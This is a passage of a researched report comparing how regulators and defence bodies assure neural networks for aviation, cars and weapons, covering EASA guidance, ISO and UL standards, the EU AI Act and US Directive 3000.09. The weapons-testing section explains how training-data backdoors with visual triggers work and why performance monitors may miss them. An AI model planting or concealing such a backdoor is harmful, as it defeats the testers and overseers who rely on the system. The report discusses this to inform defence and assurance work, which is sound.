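### From test results to a failure probability

Aviation engineers do not normally assign a failure probability to software. EASA makes an exception for neural networks when a safety assessment needs numbers. The developer takes the network's measured error rate, adds a margin for the generalisation gap, and converts the result into a probability for each way the network can fail. The developer then calculates how other parts of the system, such as a check that compares successive images, change that probability.

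This is close to the method Pai used for the "No Entry" signs, and it has the same weaknesses. EASA warns that the bounds are averages over all inputs, so the developer must look for parts of the operating domain where errors cluster. If the design relies on two networks being independent, the developer should check that their errors are uncorrelated. EASA also admits that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

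Aviation grades how rigorously a function must be developed by how serious its failure could be: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. EASA will initially not accept learned aircraft components that need grade A or B. Designers can sometimes lower a component's grade by backing it up with an independent one, but EASA does not allow this for parts of a learned component. The "No Entry" sign warning would be allowed under this limit, since a missed warning is a minor failure. The landing aid that Forsberg and colleagues described probably would not be, because its designers rated one of its failures as catastrophic.

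### Rules still in draft

None of this is binding yet. EASA's first proposed rules on AI date from 10 November 2025, according to its paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025).

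On 3 June 2026 EASA also published a draft extension of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August. The draft adds material on systems that learn by trial and error, systems built on explicit rules, and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all.

The joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE is late. Its first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. *WG-114*, the working group's web page, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. For aircraft, its limit is grade C, the same as EASA's. But for air traffic control software, the 2025 draft included grades that EASA's 2024 guidance excludes, so a developer could follow the standard and still have no route to approval in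 Europe.

In the United States, the FAA wants to start with lower-risk uses and learn from experience. It insists that the designer, not the AI, is responsible for how a system behaves, so it avoids describing AI in human terms. Its roadmap offers principles and plans rather than a finished method. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a US government report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

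Applicants do not have to wait for general rules, because a regulator can write special conditions for one product, as EASA was already doing for AI projects in 2023. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, the head of EASA's AI programme said that in early 2026 the agency might certify an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft. There seems to be no public confirmation that EASA has certified this or any other learned vision system for a safety-critical task in flight.

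The FAA notes that ACAS X, a collision-avoidance standard, already uses risk models developed with machine learning. Its advice to pilots on how to avoid other aircraft comes from a very large table calculated in advance. Researchers have proposed compressing the table with neural networks, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid design that does this while keeping the advice correct. Engineers can check the networks against the original table, which gives the right answer for each entry, but no such table exists for photographs of runways.

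### Cars, factories and the assurance case

ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because a function was not good enough for the situation, as when a network labels a pedestrian "road". Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting the function's use, then search for unknown ones through road tests and simulation until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer sets the target for that search, and testing against a strict target has the same problem as any other test for rare failures.

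ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to AI components. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The British standards body BSI has published a worked example about a network that recognises traffic signs. In it, the developer turns the car's safety requirements into requirements for the network, tracks them through its development, and uses the resulting documents as evidence in a safety argument.

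UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to explain why the product is acceptably safe, support each step of the argument with evidence, and have someone independent assess the result. This argument is called an assurance case or safety case, and the standard sets no pass mark for it.

A pass mark for a traffic-sign network might be 99% accuracy on a fixed set of pictures. An assurance case would instead start from a claim about the car, such as that it will not drive dangerously fast because of a misread sign. The developer might support this with three further claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the network rarely misreads signs in the stated conditions, the car rejects readings that conflict with its map, and a monitor detects when the camera is dirty. A reviewer can then look for ways the argument could fail. For instance, if roadworks have lowered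 the speed limit, the map may be out of date and the car may reject the correct reading, a problem that the accuracy score would not reveal.

An assurance case is less crude than a pass mark, but it can also give false comfort more easily, because the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that it was badly flawed and had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a long record of flying was safe anyway.

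Researchers disagree about how useful the car standards are for neural networks. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) considers ISO 21448 and UL 4600 insufficient for AI that learns from data, partly because it is hard to specify an operating domain mathematically. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses AI components directly, but it cannot remove that difficulty.

Similar guidance is appearing in other industries. In October 2025, Bureau Veritas, a French company that inspects ships and industrial equipment, issued its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems*. The guidelines follow much the same order as EASA's steps, from a description of the system's use through risk, data and development to monitoring and maintenance.

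### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in its instructions, but the law sets no minimum figure. Providers must also take suitable measures against deliberate attacks, including tampering with training data and adversarial examples. Standard Intelligence's *AI-specific threats*, a guide for companies, says that conventional cybersecurity frameworks do not address attacks that exploit how a model learns and responds.

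The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 to systems in listed sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, but the Act requires EU authorities to take its standards for high-risk systems into account when they write rules for those industries. EASA presents its proposal of November 2025 as a response to that part of the Act. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, such as an army's target recogniser.

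### Who approves a weapon?

Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not require a person to approve every shot.

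Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins. Before the weapons are fielded, the Defense Department's heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve them. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, but not the check that the weapon is lawful.

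The evidence comes largely from testing. Under the directive, as quoted in the National Academies' 2023 study for the Air Force, the department's director of operational testing evaluates whether developers have rigorously tested the weapons the office oversees in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The tests should give sufficient confidence that the probability and consequences of failure are as low as possible, but the directive gives no figure for "sufficient". If training changes a weapon's behavior after approval, the weapon must be tested again.

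The department has a separate process for accepting the risk of accidents. Its acquisition rules use the risk categories in MIL-STD-882E. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks, but serious risks must be accepted by a more senior executive and high risks by the service's top acquisition official. Representatives of the troops who will use the equipment must also agree to any serious or high risk. These officials weigh the evidence and formally accept the remaining risk, whereas a civil regulator decides whether an applicant has met a rule.

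Testing has two stages, and the department has issued guidance on AI for both. Developmental tests, often in a laboratory, show whether a system meets its specification. In operational tests, troops use the system in realistic conditions. The National Academies' committee thought that developmental tests using images kept back from training could reveal attacks that make a network worse overall, and that operational tests could show where field conditions had degraded it and whether it needed retraining.

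Neither kind reliably finds a backdoor. An attacker creates one by altering some of the training images so that the network learns to respond to a trigger, such as a particular mark painted on a vehicle. The network behaves normally until the trigger appears in an image. The committee called it "intractable" to test for every possible trigger. It recommended protecting the training data and using "red teams", groups who play the enemy, to look for weaknesses that testers can then check. It also wanted monitors to detect drops in performance during use. Testers can evaluate these monitors by planting a backdoor themselves.

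Such a monitor would detect a network that failed often, but it would probably miss a backdoor that hid one truck on one day, which may be all an enemy needs. The committee also cautioned against focusing too narrowly on AI, because ordinary threats, such as software flaws and insiders, often matter more than attacks on the network itself. RAND's researchers shared this view.

Tests of this kind need specialists, and the US has cut the number who oversee them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational testing to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The armed services run most tests themselves, so the number of tests need not fall by half. But the office now has fewer people to check the services' work independently, on AI systems as well as ships, aircraft and missiles.

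Britain relies more openly on assurance cases. The Ministry of Defence's safety standard for equipment requires contractors to produce a safety case for a stated use in a stated environment. Senior people named as duty holders are personally responsible for risks to life from the activities they oversee, and must show that those risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In November 2024 the ministry added a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, which applies throughout the life of a system. Elsewhere in Europe the work is at an earlier stage. In *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a white paper for the European Defence Agency, Costa Giraldo, De Jonge and colleagues describe their survey of testing and certification needs as "food for thought".

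In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that frontier AI systems, which his company builds, were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for defence. He was writing about large general-purpose models. A small network trained to recognise a few vehicles could be either more or less reliable than these, and the makers of such networks rarely publish evidence of their reliability.

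### Error rates and attacks

The table compares six of these documents on the two points that matter most to JASON's argument.

| Document | Error rate for the network | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance (2024) | None fixed; the developer derives one where the safety assessment needs it | The developer must assess attacks through inputs, training data and repeated queries, then test the defences |
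| SAE and EUROCAE draft (2025) | Performance thresholds for each system | Outside the first edition; a separate report is in draft |
| ISO 21448 | None fixed; the developer sets the criteria | Excluded |
| UL 4600 | None fixed; the developer argues that the risk is acceptable | The developer must have a security plan |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None fixed; the provider declares the accuracy | Suitable measures against poisoned data and adversarial examples |
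| US Directive 3000.09 | None fixed | Tests must include realistic enemy action |

It makes sense not to set one error rate for every network, because a rate acceptable for Pai's sign warning would be far too high for a weapon that fires without a check. But without a fixed rate, much depends on the developer's assumptions and on whether the reviewer has the skill and time to challenge them.

Attacks are harder to fit into any of these schemes. None of the six documents sets a perturbation budget or specifies how much effort to assume an attacker will make. EASA admits that no protective measure has proved effective in all cases, and expects the protection of an AI system to weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore asks for designs that fail safely when someone finds a new attack. This is sensible for an airliner, where the pilot can usually take back control,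 but less useful to an army, because an enemy that makes a target recogniser shut down has achieved much of its aim.

### Too demanding, or not demanding enough?

Some critics doubt that networks can meet safety standards at all. The New Lines Institute (2026), a US think tank, argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical settings has sharply limited its economic benefits and will continue to do so. It objects that benchmark scores improve without giving any guarantee. George Pappas, an engineer who chaired a National Academies committee on the subject, said in the Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion.

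The contrast fairly describes two cultures, but the numbers measure different things. Researchers usually count a network's errors per image, while aviation's limit of one in a billion applies to catastrophic failures of whole functions per flight hour.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for changes in research, training and engineering practice, and for judging whole systems rather than algorithms in isolation. In the summary, the National Academies attribute part of the problem to the different norms, standards and cultures of those who build safety-critical systems and those who develop machine learning. The committee wants the public to be kept informed of the risks and benefits, with standards and regulation supporting safety, rather than asked to trust such systems broadly.

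An example from the National Academies shows why regulators care so much about the operating domain. A drone that learned to race by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it after a slight change to the track. Its time on the original track would have been excellent evidence of its performance on that track, but not on others.

Developers also complain that regulators tell them what to achieve but not how. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center point out that EASA asks developers to define an operating domain without specifying tools or methods. They propose a step-by-step procedure and tried it on a collision-avoidance system, where it produced a more detailed description of the domain than earlier attempts. They acknowledge that it meets only some of EASA's objectives. Collision avoidance is also an easier case than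 vision because it has only a handful of inputs, while nobody has a complete list of what can make a runway look different.

EASA's answer is partly that the methods are still being developed. *MLEAP final deliverable* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) reports on a research project, funded by EASA, on how to measure whether data are representative and whether networks generalise and resist disturbance. EASA also accepts that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives, so it keeps networks out of the most critical functions. This is consistent, but it means the guidance does not yet address the cases in which an error would be catastrophic.

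Caution also has drawbacks. The FAA recognises that uncertainty about acceptable methods discourages companies from bringing products to market, and EASA notes that some AI applications bring safety benefits that conventional methods could not. EASA's test is that AI should add no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. That comparison gives no clear answer when no traditional system does the job, for example when a pilot would otherwise watch for traffic unaided. A regulator would then have to either compare the network with the pilot or hold it to the limits for aircraft equipment.
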